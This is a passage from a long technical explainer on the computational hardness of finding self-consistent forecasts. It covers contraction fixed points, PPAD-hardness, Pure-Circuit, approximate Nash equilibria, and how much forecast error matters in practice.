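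| up to 1 + ε/0.0147 | the search is PPAD-hard | no fast method unless PPAD is easy |

Diakonikolas also describes maps for which finding a consistent forecast remains easy with ρ as high as 1.4. Two forecasts may lead to outcomes up to 1.4 times as far apart as the forecasts are, but only if at least one forecast is badly wrong. The permitted factor falls towards 1 as the residuals approach zero. This would fit campaigns that react much more strongly to badly wrong forecasts than to accurate ones.

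### Strong reactions against the forecast

Some maps with ρ well above 1 are easy because people react against the forecast. Suppose f(p) = 1.5 - 2p, again limited to values between 0 and 1. The self-consistent forecast is 0.5 and ρ is 2. Republishing from 0.6 gives 0.3, 0.9, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. But if the forecaster moves only a third of the way from each forecast to its outcome, the forecast after 0.6 is 0.5.

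With many districts, we can compare two forecasts by multiplying the change in each district's forecast by the change in its outcome and adding the products. This sum tends to be negative if people react against the forecast. If the sum is at most the sum of the squared changes in the forecasts for every pair of forecasts, a self-consistent forecast can be found in polynomial time. This follows from an algorithm that *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p* (Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang, 2026) describes as essentially already known. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the Lipschitz constant, so the problem remains tractable even when people react very strongly.

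### Other measures of distance

Suppose the outcome in each of 100 districts depends only on p₁, the forecast for the first district, so that f_i = 0.2 + 0.6p₁ for every i. Raising p₁ by 0.1 raises each outcome by 0.06. The largest change in any district shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, but the straight-line distance grows from 0.1 to 0.6, so ρ is 6 by that measure. Republishing still converges to 0.5 in every district.

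Anagnostides and colleagues show that retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1 under any of the usual measures of distance. Many of these are ℓ_p norms, which raise each gap to the power p, add the results and take the pth root. Straight-line distance is the case p = 2, and the largest gap is the limit as p grows, written ℓ_∞. Retraining is slow when ρ is extremely close to 1, and until 2026 a fast alternative was known only for the ℓ₂ norm.

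In July 2026, Daskalakis and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for every even p. Their example is a map with three numbers that can stretch straight-line distances by about 3 per cent but always shrinks ℓ₄ distances by at least 6 per cent.

The ellipsoid method's cut no longer works directly, because the forecasts closer to f(x) than to x in ℓ₄ distance don't lie on one side of a straight line. But the unknown solution x* satisfies a condition containing only x*_i, its square and its cube for each district i. If we treat these three powers as separate unknowns, the condition is linear, so the algorithm can make straight cuts in a larger space. With other values of p, the distance formula contains absolute values, which no short list of powers can represent.

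The algorithm also helps a forecaster who doesn't know ρ. Any two queries give a lower bound on ρ, but no number of queries can prove that it is below 1. A version of the algorithm returns an approximately self-consistent forecast, two forecasts that the map moves further apart, or a forecast whose outcome is outside the permitted range. The second result would prove that ρ is above 1 in that norm.

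### The largest gap and simple stochastic games

The ℓ_∞ norm is a natural choice for forecasts because it measures the largest error in any district. An ℓ_p norm with a large even p approximates it, but Daskalakis and colleagues calculate that p would have to be about log(d)/(1 - ρ), where d is the number of districts. For 100 districts and ρ = 0.999999, p would be about 4.6 million, and the running time grows with p.

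Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, give a better approach. They split the districts into two groups and search for one group's forecasts inside a search for the other's. Nested bisection has the same structure, but it failed because the inner solution could jump. When ρ is at most 1 in the ℓ_∞ norm, the forecaster can prevent jumps by requiring any two inner solutions to be no further apart than the outer forecasts that led to them.

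Each earlier inner solution then confines the new one to a box. Every two of these boxes overlap, and since their sides are parallel, this means that all of them share a common region. That region contains a suitable inner solution.

In 2026, Andrei Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher used this splitting to get the first algorithm for ℓ_∞ whose running time is less than exponential in d. The time grows like (d log(1/ε))^(c√d) for some constant c. If c is 1, 100 districts and six digits take about 10³³ steps. About 2,000 queries are enough, again ignoring constants, so nearly all the work is computing between queries.

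Researchers have a further reason to doubt that a polynomial-time algorithm for ℓ_∞ will be easy to find. In a simple stochastic game, a token moves around a network. At some points one player chooses the next move, at others an opponent chooses, and at the rest chance decides. The first player wins if the token reaches a target. A list of the first player's winning chances from each point is correct if it passes a consistency test:

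- Where the first player chooses, the chance equals the highest among the next points.
- Where the opponent chooses, it equals the lowest.
- Where chance decides, it equals the average.

If the game has a tiny probability of stopping at each move, these rules define a map that shrinks ℓ_∞ distances, and the map's fixed point gives the winning chances. A polynomial-time method for finding the fixed points of all such maps would therefore solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, which has been an open problem for decades.

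The problem is now partly solved. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, report that an OpenAI preprint gives an algorithm that solves a wider family of games in time 2^(c(log L)²), where L is the length of the input and c is a constant. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Their own algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of points where chance decides stays fixed as the game grows.

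The OpenAI result weakens the case that the ℓ_∞ problem is hard, but it doesn't solve the problem, because most maps that shrink ℓ_∞ distances don't come from games. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues still described it as an open question whether even the games can be solved in polynomial time.

### Forecasts that only encourage

If a better forecast anywhere never hurts the party's chance anywhere, a different theorem applies. Alfred Tarski proved that such a map always has a fixed point, even if outcomes jump. Suppose that donors, unlike the earlier ones who gave only to likely losers, prefer to back winners:

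- District 1 has a chance of 0.3, or 0.6 if the forecast for district 2 is at least 0.25.
- District 2 has a chance of 0.2, or 0.5 if the forecast for district 1 is at least 0.5.

Starting from 0 in both districts and republishing the outcome gives 0.3 and 0.2, while starting from 1 in both gives 0.6 and 0.5. Both resulting forecasts are self-consistent.

For rising maps of any strength, a forecaster can find a nearly consistent forecast by starting at zero in every district and repeatedly using the outcome as the next forecast. The first outcome can't be below zero, so the second forecast is at least as high as the first in every district. Because the map is rising, the second outcome is then at least as high as the first, and so on. If the forecaster rounds each outcome down to a whole percentage point, every round before the last must raise at least one district's forecast by at least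 a point. With 435 districts, the process must stop within about 43,500 rounds, leaving a residual below one point in every district.

With more digits, climbing becomes slow, and nested bisection can be faster. For d districts and a grid with n points a side, nested bisection takes about (log n)^d queries. In 2022, Xi Chen and Yuhao Li roughly halved the exponent, to (d + 1)/2 rounded up. For ten districts and 20 digits, that reduces the number of queries from about 10¹⁸ to about 10¹¹, ignoring constants, while climbing could take 10²¹. Etessami, Papadimitriou, Rubinstein and Yannakakis proved in 2020 that even two districts require a number of queries proportional to (log n)² in the worst case.

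Being able to read the program for f may not help a forecaster much. Batziou and colleagues proved in 2026 that a polynomial-time algorithm for Tarski fixed points would break cryptographic assumptions. Consistent forecasts for rising maps are therefore easy to find at everyday tolerances, but probably not when the forecaster wants many digits for many districts.

The campaign that shifts effort between two districts doesn't give a rising map, because a higher forecast in one district lowers the party's chance there. Finding a consistent forecast is still easy in that example because ρ is only 0.6. A national campaign with both momentum and complacency might have neither a rising map nor a low ρ.

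### Responses from people pursuing their own interests

The hard maps in these proofs can be any functions of the required strength. In practice, reactions come from people pursuing their own interests, which may rule out the hard maps. Strategic classification is a standard model of such reactions. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and each applicant can spend money or effort to change the information the rule uses, such as by opening extra accounts to improve a credit score.

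Two related problems are known to be hard. Finding the rule that classifies most accurately after everyone has reacted is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that it is PLS-hard to find a rule that cannot be improved by changing a single applicant's label. PLS is the class of searches that improve an answer step by step until no step helps.

Neither result concerns stable rules, which correspond to self-consistent forecasts. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable rule is PPAD-hard if the decision-maker also controls the applicants' costs, for example through audits and penalties. Their proof starts with a two-player game. Each of the decision-maker's strategies becomes a rule with its own costs, and each of the opponent's strategies becomes a profile that applicants can adopt. The costs are large enough to determine what the applicants do, so a stable rule gives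 an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game.

When the costs are fixed, the proof no longer works, and the complexity of finding a stable rule is unknown. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect this case may be easier because its payoffs have a more restricted structure.

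## How much error must be allowed before the search becomes easy?

A forecaster who accepts errors of up to 50 percentage points in each entry can publish 50% for everything, because every probability is within 50 points of 50%. At any smaller tolerance, even 49 points, finding a suitable forecast is PPAD-hard when the forecast covers many quantities and people react sharply enough. For some special kinds of outcome map, such as those from two-player games, the search becomes easier at tolerances below 50 points.

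### A small residual or a nearby solution

These tolerances apply to the residual, the gap between a forecast and its outcome, not to the distance from an exactly self-consistent forecast. Suppose f(p) = 0.99p + 0.001. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.1, but announcing 0.9 produces an outcome of 0.892, a residual of 0.008. No forecast between 0 and 1 has a residual above 0.009. A forecaster who accepts a residual of 0.01 can therefore publish any forecast, but getting within 0.01 of the self-consistent one still requires a search.

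Requiring a forecast to be close to a fixed point is stricter than requiring a small residual. Unless the outcome map is very steep, a forecast close to a fixed point also has a small residual. If the map's Lipschitz constant L is below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the residual divided by 1 - L. For the announcement of 0.9, this bound is 0.008/0.01 = 0.8. If L is 1 or more, a small residual does not, in general, limit the distance.

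In 2010, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis showed how much harder it may be to get near a fixed point. They defined FIXP, the class of search problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is as hard as any problem in FIXP. If the maps are piecewise linear, they have rational fixed points and the class shrinks to PPAD.

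Etessami and Yannakakis compared the search for a nearby solution with the square-root-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether the square roots of a list of whole numbers add up to at most a target k. Calculating the roots is easy, but two sums can be extremely close. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. For longer lists, nobody could show that a reasonable number of digits is always enough to settle the comparison, or even that the problem is in NP.

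They built three-player games in which the equilibrium probability of one action is close to either 1 or 0, depending on the answer to such a comparison. Anyone who could always get within 0.49 of an exact equilibrium could therefore solve the square-root-sum problem.

A similar outcome map shows how a forecast with a small residual can still be far from the true solution. In the solution, some of the numbers are scaled square roots, another is the gap between their sum and k, and each later number magnifies the one before it until the last is near 0 or 1. If one square root in the forecast is wrong in the fiftieth decimal place, its residual is negligible and all the other numbers can match their outcomes exactly, but the last number may be 0 when the true solution has 1.

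A forecast with a small residual is the easier kind to find, because that search stays within PPAD. This doesn't settle whether people who use forecasts should be satisfied with a small residual.

### From dozens of decimal places to a fixed tolerance

Chen, Deng and Teng extended the hardness result from exponentially small tolerances to polynomially small ones by using the generalised circuit problem. A generalised circuit is a network of gates that perform operations such as addition, subtraction and comparison, and its connections may form loops. A solution gives every gate a value between 0 and 1 that is within ε of what the gate computes from its inputs, except that a comparison gate may take any value if its inputs are within ε of each other. We can read this as a forecasting problem in which the forecaster publishes a value for every gate and the outcome is what each gate computes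 from the published values.

Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proved hardness without requiring the tolerance to shrink as the problem grows. For some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when each player has two actions and interacts with only three others. Finding an ε-approximate solution to a generalised circuit is also PPAD-complete for some constant ε. The forecaster's search therefore remains hard even if an error of that fixed size is allowed.

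Rubinstein didn't calculate the constant, and it would be extremely small. In *Pure-Circuit*, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022) pointed out that his theorem doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm with an error of 0.001, which would be good enough for most practical purposes. They set out to prove hardness for noticeable errors.

### Pure-Circuit

Their method starts from a puzzle with three possible values: 0, 1 and "garbage". The puzzle is again a network with loops, and three kinds of gate are enough:

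- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- OR gives 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both inputs are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs. If the input is garbage, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

In all other cases the gates may output anything. Only PURIFY prevents the solver from giving every node the value garbage. The solver has to assign some real values, and these may force others.

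For example, suppose PURIFY takes u as input and outputs v and w, and NOT takes v as input and outputs u. If u is 0, then v is 0, so u must be 1, a contradiction. If u is 1, the same argument makes it 0. So u is garbage. The value of v must be garbage too, because if v were 0 or 1, u would have to be 0 or 1. Therefore w must be 0 or 1, and either value is allowed.

Deligkas and colleagues proved that solving such puzzles is PPAD-complete. Their circuits compute the colours in a high-dimensional variant of Sperner's lemma. A tree of PURIFY gates makes many copies of a point, most of them free of garbage. The circuit computes each copy's colour and feeds the colours back, which changes the point unless it is a solution.

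We can turn any Pure-Circuit puzzle into an outcome map. With a tolerance of 0.4, a forecast of at most 0.4 stands for 0, one of at least 0.6 stands for 1, and anything in between stands for garbage. For NOT and OR, the outcome changes steadily between 0 and 1 as the relevant input moves from 0.4 to 0.6. For PURIFY, the first output's outcome rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0.4 to 0.5, and the second output's outcome does the same as the input goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

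If the input to PURIFY is 0.47, the first output's outcome is 0.7, so a forecast within 0.4 of that outcome could stand for 0, 1 or garbage. But the second output's outcome is 0, so any forecast within 0.4 of it stands for 0, as the puzzle requires. Every forecast with a residual of at most 0.4 in each entry therefore solves the puzzle.

This map has a Lipschitz constant of 10 when we measure distance by the largest gap. The construction works for every tolerance ε below 0.5, with a Lipschitz constant of 2/(1 - 2ε), which is 100 at ε = 0.49. The hardness requires many published numbers but not complicated reactions, since each outcome depends on at most two of the numbers.

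Less flexible reactions can lower the threshold. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) proved that the generalised circuit problem is PPAD-complete for every constant tolerance below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time at 1/6 or above. At exactly 1/6, the algorithm starts with every value undecided and lets the gates gradually settle their outputs. It then needs only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. The comparison gates are too imprecise at this tolerance to rule out such a solution.

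### Saying 50% for everything

In games, the allowed error ε is usually the most a player can gain by deviating from the forecast, with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/2 in games where each player has two actions and a payoff that depends only on a few neighbours.

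If an error of 1/2 is allowed, a forecast of 50% for every action is enough. When all the players toss fair coins, each chooses their better action half the time. They therefore earn at least half of what that action would earn, so switching to it can't gain them more than 1/2.

The proof of hardness below 1/2 represents each Pure-Circuit value by a group of players. With a tolerance of 0.4, a player may choose the better of two actions with a probability of only 0.53, even when that action earns almost 1 and the other earns almost 0. One player's choice therefore doesn't reliably show the intended value, but the majority choice of a large group does. The two outputs of PURIFY use slightly different thresholds, one just below half the group and the other just above.

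The formula in the proof gives groups of 8,619 players for a tolerance of 0.4. The group size stays fixed as the puzzle grows, so the reduction takes polynomial time. The majority rule behind each player's payoffs is short, but a full payoff table for a single player would have more than 10^2,500 entries. These games are very different from anything a real forecaster would meet.

The guarantee for uniform mixing also concerns payoffs, not accuracy. If players see a forecast of 50% for every action and each chooses the better action, the outcomes may all be either 0% or 100%, in which case the forecast is off by 50 percentage points on every one.

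Assuming that PPAD problems are hard, the theorem rules out a fast method that guarantees an error below 1/2 on every game. Many games and outcome maps still allow much better forecasts, so a forecaster needn't settle for 50%. For the campaign that shifts effort between two districts, announcing 50% for both produces chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The residual is 0.1, and publishing the resulting chances as the next forecast soon reduces it further.

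A forecaster can also forecast 50% only for the players who are hard to predict. Deligkas and colleagues look for a player with an action that is nearly best whatever the neighbours do. They fix that player's action, simplify the game, and repeat until no such player remains, then assign 50% to everyone left.

This method is designed for a stricter kind of equilibrium, called well-supported, in which players use only actions that earn within ε of the best one. Uniform mixing alone can fail this test badly, because players may use a worthless action half the time. If each player has at most d neighbours who affect their payoff, the method achieves ε = 1 - 2/(2ᵈ + 1), and achieving any smaller ε is PPAD-complete. This ε is 0.6 for two neighbours and 0.998 for ten. Since every forecast meets a tolerance of 1, the guarantee is almost trivial when players have many neighbours.

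### Two players with many actions

When two players have N actions each, a forecast contains 2N probabilities, but finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is easier than in a large network of players. In 2003, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that these two-player games always have an approximate equilibrium that uses only a few actions.

Their argument starts with an exact equilibrium, which exists even if nobody knows it. Each player draws k actions at random from their equilibrium strategy, then plays uniformly from that sample. If k is large enough, every action earns almost the same against the opponent's sample as against the opponent's full strategy. The sampled actions were best replies to the full strategy, so if no payoff changes by more than ε/2, they are at most ε worse than the best reply to the sample. The samples then form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

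The chance that a given payoff changes by more than ε/2 is at most 2exp(-kε²/2). There are 2N payoffs, one for each action of each player. If k is above 2 ln(4N)/ε², these chances add up to less than 1, so at least one pair of samples must keep every payoff within ε/2 of its original value. The forecaster can't draw from an unknown equilibrium but can try every possible pair of samples.

With a million actions per player and ε = 0.1, samples of 3,041 actions are large enough, but that still leaves more than 10^17,000 pairs to try. The method matters mainly because its running time grows as N^(c log N/ε²) for some constant c. For a fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only logarithmically with N. Deligkas and colleagues explain in their Pure-Circuit paper that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game therefore can't be PPAD-hard for a constant ε unless every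 problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Rubinstein showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that, for some constant ε, exhaustive search over samples is close to the best possible if PPAD-ETH holds. PPAD-ETH is the conjecture that solving End-of-the-Line takes nearly 2ⁿ steps on inputs of size n. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* explains that his reduction turns such an input into a game with about N = 2^√n actions. Exhaustive search on that game takes about N^(log N) = 2ⁿ steps, so a much faster algorithm would contradict the conjecture.

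One way to get a game of that size is to start with a puzzle of n variables, each sharing a constraint with a few others, and let each action assign values to a block of about √n variables. Given two random blocks, there is a good chance that some variable in one shares a constraint with a variable in the other, much as two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. The payoffs can therefore test whether the players' values fit together, even though each action covers only a small part of the puzzle.

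*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the lower bound to tolerances that shrink as the game grows. Equal blocks give an exponent of about log N/ε. The paper raises this to nearly log N/ε², the exponent of the sampling method, by using blocks of different sizes for the two players and a compact code for the values in the larger blocks. The bound assumes PPAD-ETH and the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which concerns forecasts that are right about most quantities but not all. Under those assumptions, halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the exponent in the worst case.

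### What polynomial time can achieve

Polynomial-time methods exist for larger errors. A simple one for two players guarantees an error of at most 1/2. It starts with any action for the row player, finds the column player's best reply to it, and then finds the row player's best reply to that. The row player plays the original action and the new one with equal probability, while the column player always plays their reply. Half the time the row player uses a best reply, and half the time the column player faces the action to which their reply is best, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by switching.

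Researchers lowered this guarantee to 0.382, 0.364 and then 0.3393, where it stayed for fifteen years before reaching 1/3. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li) reduced it to about 0.30954, plus an arbitrarily small amount. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts both strategies to shrink the larger of the two possible gains. When no small adjustment helps, it mixes in other strategies to get a better pair. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed the algorithm and developed the proof of its guarantee. Nobody knows how much further the guarantee can fall, since Rubinstein's lower bound applies only to errors below some tiny, unspecified constant.

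The guarantees get worse with more players. For k players, a method from 2008 achieves 1 - 1/k, or 0.9 for ten players. Later methods improve on this, but their guarantees also approach 1 as k grows. Deng and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under PPAD-ETH, no guarantee below 1 can hold in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. At a tolerance of 0.99, for example, the search needs quasi-polynomial time for some fixed number of players. That number must be above 100, because the 2008 method achieves 0.99 for 100 players.

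The proof turns a two-player game G into a larger game H. Each player of H chooses a list of t pairs of actions for G, one pair for each round. In every round, a filter reduces the weight of lists whose current pair would earn too little in G against the mixture of the remaining lists. This cuts the total weight to a fixed fraction q of what it was before the round. A player of H earns 1 if their list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. With q = 0.9 and 50 rounds, the average payoff is at most about 0.005.

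If the mixture were far from an equilibrium of G in every round, a list of the best pair for each round would almost certainly keep its full weight. The players could then gain almost 1 on average by switching to that list. So any forecast of H under which they could gain noticeably less reveals an approximate equilibrium of G.

If PPAD-ETH holds, the result also disproves a conjecture by Deligkas and colleagues that a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve an error of 1/2 in graphical games even when players have more than two actions. The result applies to graphical games because the games that Deng and colleagues constructed have a fixed number of players, and any such game is also a graphical game in which all players are neighbours.

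### Being right about most quantities

The search can become much easier if the forecaster instead aims to get most entries nearly right and gives up on the rest. Suppose 1,001 districts form a loop, and each district's outcome is the opposite of the forecast for the one before. The forecaster can accept an error in the first entry and work out the others in order, announcing 1 for the first district, 0 for the second, 1 for the third and so on. Only the first entry is wrong, because the last forecast is 1, which makes the first outcome 0.

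Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that this kind of concession doesn't always help. For generalised circuits, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that there are constants ε and δ above zero for which it is PPAD-hard to get all but a fraction δ of the gates right to within ε. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a version in which each gate has at most two inputs and each value feeds into at most two places.

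The name refers to probabilistically checkable proofs. The PCP theorem for NP shows that proofs can be rewritten so that a checker can catch most false ones by reading only a few random places. Here the assignment of values serves as the proof. If every assignment that doesn't reveal a solution to the original problem gets at least 1% of the gates wrong, then checking 300 random gates will catch such an assignment about 95% of the time.

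Rubinstein had already proved in 2016 that getting most players right is PPAD-hard in games with many players, each with two actions, and that it takes exponentially many queries. But in those games a player's payoff may depend on many others. Extending the result to networks where each player has only a few neighbours was harder, because a few wrong entries might cut such a network into manageable pieces. Another obstacle was that the standard proofs of the PCP theorem rely on checking discrete values, while the constraints in PPAD problems are continuous.

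In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture, produced by one of its models. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that the proof covers the original, stronger version, in which the size of the new problem grows only slightly faster than that of the old one. The paper still treats the conjecture as an assumption. The slow growth matters for lower bounds on running time. If the proof is correct, Golowich's result, for instance, needs to assume only PPAD-ETH.

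If the conjecture is true, letting a forecaster be wrong about a small fixed share of the entries does not make the search easy in general, even if each outcome depends on only two published numbers. Aiming for a small average error wouldn't help either. If the average residual is at most εδ, then at most a fraction δ of the entries can have residuals above ε, so achieving that average is at least as hard as getting all but a fraction δ of the entries within ε. If ε and δ were both 0.01, for example, that average would be 0.0001, although the true constants may be smaller.

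The conjecture also has consequences for announced prices in Fisher markets, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for a fixed supply of goods. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that the conjecture is equivalent to hardness for a class of these markets. If the conjecture is true, then for some constant errors it is PPAD-hard to find prices at which supply roughly matches demand and most buyers get nearly the best bundles they can afford.

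Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that if more than a fifth of the gates in a generalised circuit may be wrong, a polynomial-time algorithm can get the rest right to within any constant ε. The algorithm chooses which gates to allow to be wrong so that the remaining loops involve only a bounded number of gates. It then solves each small group by brute force and compares the solution with two simple assignments.

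Breaking up loops also works for other outcome maps with a fixed Lipschitz constant, if each outcome depends on at most two published numbers. A forecaster who knows these dependencies has to give up on slightly more than a quarter of the entries at most. Nobody has determined how small that share can get before the search becomes hard.

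## Is an approximately self-consistent forecast good enough?

A forecast with a small residual is usually good enough for a reader who wants to know the chance of a single event. It may be useless to someone who wants to know where events will settle after repeated forecasts, and it can mislead a reader whose decision depends on a threshold close to the forecast value. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy may also prefer a different forecast, even when the self-consistent one is easy to find.

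### The cost in accuracy

Suppose a forecaster announces that a party has a 0.30 chance of winning a seat, and the announcement makes the true chance 0.31. The squared error is 0.49 if the party wins and 0.09 if it loses, which averages 0.2140. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split this average into two parts:

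(p - f(p))² + f(p)(1 - f(p)).

The first part, 0.0001, is the squared residual. The second, 0.2139, is the variance of the outcome, which remains even when the forecast is exactly right. The forecaster's mistake accounts for about 1/2,100 of the expected error.

The log score, another common measure, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Announcing 0.30 when the true probability is 0.31 lowers the expected score by about 0.00024 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

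An observer would struggle to notice such a small error. Detecting it with 80 per cent probability, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, would take roughly 16,500 independent trials under the same forecast, or 33,000 years of elections held every two years.

The same residual matters more when the event is rare. If the forecast is 0.001 and the true chance is 0.011, the residual still adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error, but the true chance is 11 times the forecast. The loss in log score is about 70 times as large as before, and fewer than 300 trials are enough to detect the error. For rare events, a forecaster should therefore set the tolerance as a fraction of the probability.

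### Errors across many districts

Suppose a forecaster announces that a party has a 0.50 chance of winning each of 435 districts, and the true chance in each is 0.51. The party's expected total is then 221.85 seats instead of 217.5. If the results are independent, the forecast implies a 0.50 chance of a majority, but the true chance is about 0.66. An error of one point in every district therefore produces an error of 16 points in the chance of a majority, which is the number most readers care about. In real elections, district results tend to move together, which spreads out the possible totals and makes this error smaller.

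Pooling the districts also makes the error easier to detect. Near 0.50 the test needs about 19,600 results, or 45 elections. But if some forecasts are too high and others too low, the errors cancel in the pooled total. The observer then has to measure the discrepancy in each district and combine the measurements, which takes about 450 elections.

An observer with a record of many different events usually groups them by announced probability, which can be misleading. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example in which half the events are certain and half are impossible. A forecaster who announces 0.50 for all of them is perfectly calibrated, much like Perdomo's calibrated but uninformative predictor. If the forecaster instead announces 0.501 for the certain events and 0.499 for the impossible ones, the average gap within each group rises from zero to 0.499,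 even though each forecast changed by only 0.001 and was wrong by about 0.5 in both cases.

### Where events settle

The outcome map f(p) = min(1, p + 0.01) describes a mild bandwagon effect, in which the true chance is 0.01 above the forecast, up to a maximum of 1. No forecast has a residual above 0.01, so announcing 0.30 is as accurate as in the first example, even though the only self-consistent forecast is 1.

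If the forecaster publishes each resulting probability as the next forecast, the forecast rises from 0.30 to 0.31, then 0.32, and reaches 1 after 70 steps. No forecast is off by more than 0.01. The drift is much easier to detect than the individual errors. After ten steps the forecast is 0.40, and about 170 trials are enough to distinguish a probability of 0.40 from one of 0.30.

A forecaster who publishes once and wants to be accurate can stop at 0.30, but one who updates the forecast every day and wants to know where the race is heading needs the answer 1. Bisection finds that answer easily here, and the forecaster misses it only by accepting the first forecast with a residual of at most 0.01.

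Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes publishing a range instead of a single number. If people's reactions are continuous and rise with the forecast, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers in it would, the smallest self-consistent range runs from the chance when nobody publishes a forecast to the point that republishing would eventually reach. If the party's chance without a forecast is 0.30, the range is 0.30 to 1. Readers can see from this range that 0.30 won't last, but they learn little about the party's chance today.

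Approximate ranges can have the same problem as approximate forecasts. Heitzig calls a range ε-self-consistent if publishing it reproduces it to within ε. Publishing the single value 0.30 produces the range from 0.30 to 0.31, so a forecaster with a tolerance of 0.01 could stop immediately. Heitzig's algorithm avoids this by always rounding ranges outwards. On a grid of tenths, the outcome 0.31 rounds up to 0.4, then 0.41 rounds up to 0.5, and the upper end of the range reaches 1 after seven rounds.

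### Errors in the forecaster's model

A forecaster usually calculates the residual from a model of how people will react, and the model may be wrong. The true residual can be as large as the calculated one plus the model's error. If the model may be off by as much as 0.03, reducing the calculated residual from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers the upper limit on the true residual only from 0.031 to 0.030001.

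For example, suppose the forecaster believes that f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p for the complacent party, but the true map is f(p) = 0.77 - 0.5p. The forecast of 0.533 is exactly self-consistent in the model, but publishing it makes the real chance 0.503.

A small model error can cause a large error in the equilibrium. The bandwagon map p + 0.01 and the opposite map p - 0.01, with values kept between 0 and 1, never differ by more than 0.02, but their only fixed points are 1 and 0, respectively. A forecaster whose model may be off by 0.02 therefore can't tell whether repeated forecasts will lead to certain victory or certain defeat.

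Models this accurate may be hard to get. If a simulator returns random wins and losses, estimating f(0.30) with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,100 runs, and a standard error of 0.001 takes 210,000. With real events, a forecaster sees the outcome only for the forecast they publish, and Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to all the others as an open question. For many forecasters, uncertainty about f will be far larger than any residual they would bother to remove, so the hardness of finding the fiftieth decimal place doesn't affect them, though the hardness results for tolerances of several percentage points still do.

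### Thresholds for action

If a ticket costs 0.305 and pays 1 if the party wins, buying it is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 0.305. With a forecast of 0.30 and a true chance of 0.31, a reader wrongly declines and misses an expected gain of 0.005. If the ticket costs 0.25 or 0.40, the error doesn't change the decision. In general, the error matters only if the price lies between the forecast and the true chance, and the expected loss is never more than the gap between them (the residual).

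If readers face prices spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1 per cent of them make the wrong decision. Those readers lose 0.005 on average, so the average loss over all readers is 0.00005, exactly half the squared-error loss. But if every reader faces a price of 0.305, they all make the wrong decision.

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss as the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose by trusting the forecasts. If a forecaster always announces 0.30 when the true probability is 0.31, this loss is about 0.014, or 140 times the increase in squared error. *U-Calibration* (2023) proves that for bounded payoffs the loss is at most four times the gap between the forecast and the true probability. Halving the gap therefore halves this bound and cuts the increase in squared error to a quarter.

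A reader who knows how large a forecast's error might be can allow for it. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a medical treatment whose benefit to a patient who needs it is 19 times its harm to one who doesn't. Treating is worthwhile if the risk of disease is above 0.05. They ask whether a doctor should treat a patient whose forecast risk is 0.04, and recommend the threshold that minimises the worst possible loss. This threshold is below 0.05 when the possible error is large enough and the benefit and harm are unequal enough.

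A simplified calculation for one patient shows why the size of the error matters. If the forecast may be off by 0.01, the true risk is at most 0.05, so the doctor loses nothing by withholding treatment. If it may be off by 0.10, the true risk is between 0 and 0.14. If unnecessary treatment does 1 unit of harm, treating the patient loses at most 1 unit, while withholding treatment could lose 0.14 × 19 − 0.86 = 1.8 units, so the doctor should treat.

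*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and a guardrail that blocks outputs if the predicted risk of harm exceeds a threshold. If no self-consistent forecast exists, the software around the predictor can choose a forecast that approximately minimises the residual. The paper suggests a safety margin based on the predictor's error, but for rare harms this may leave only a narrow range of forecasts that pass. If the threshold were a 0.01 chance of harm and the forecast might be off by 0.01, only a forecast of zero would pass.

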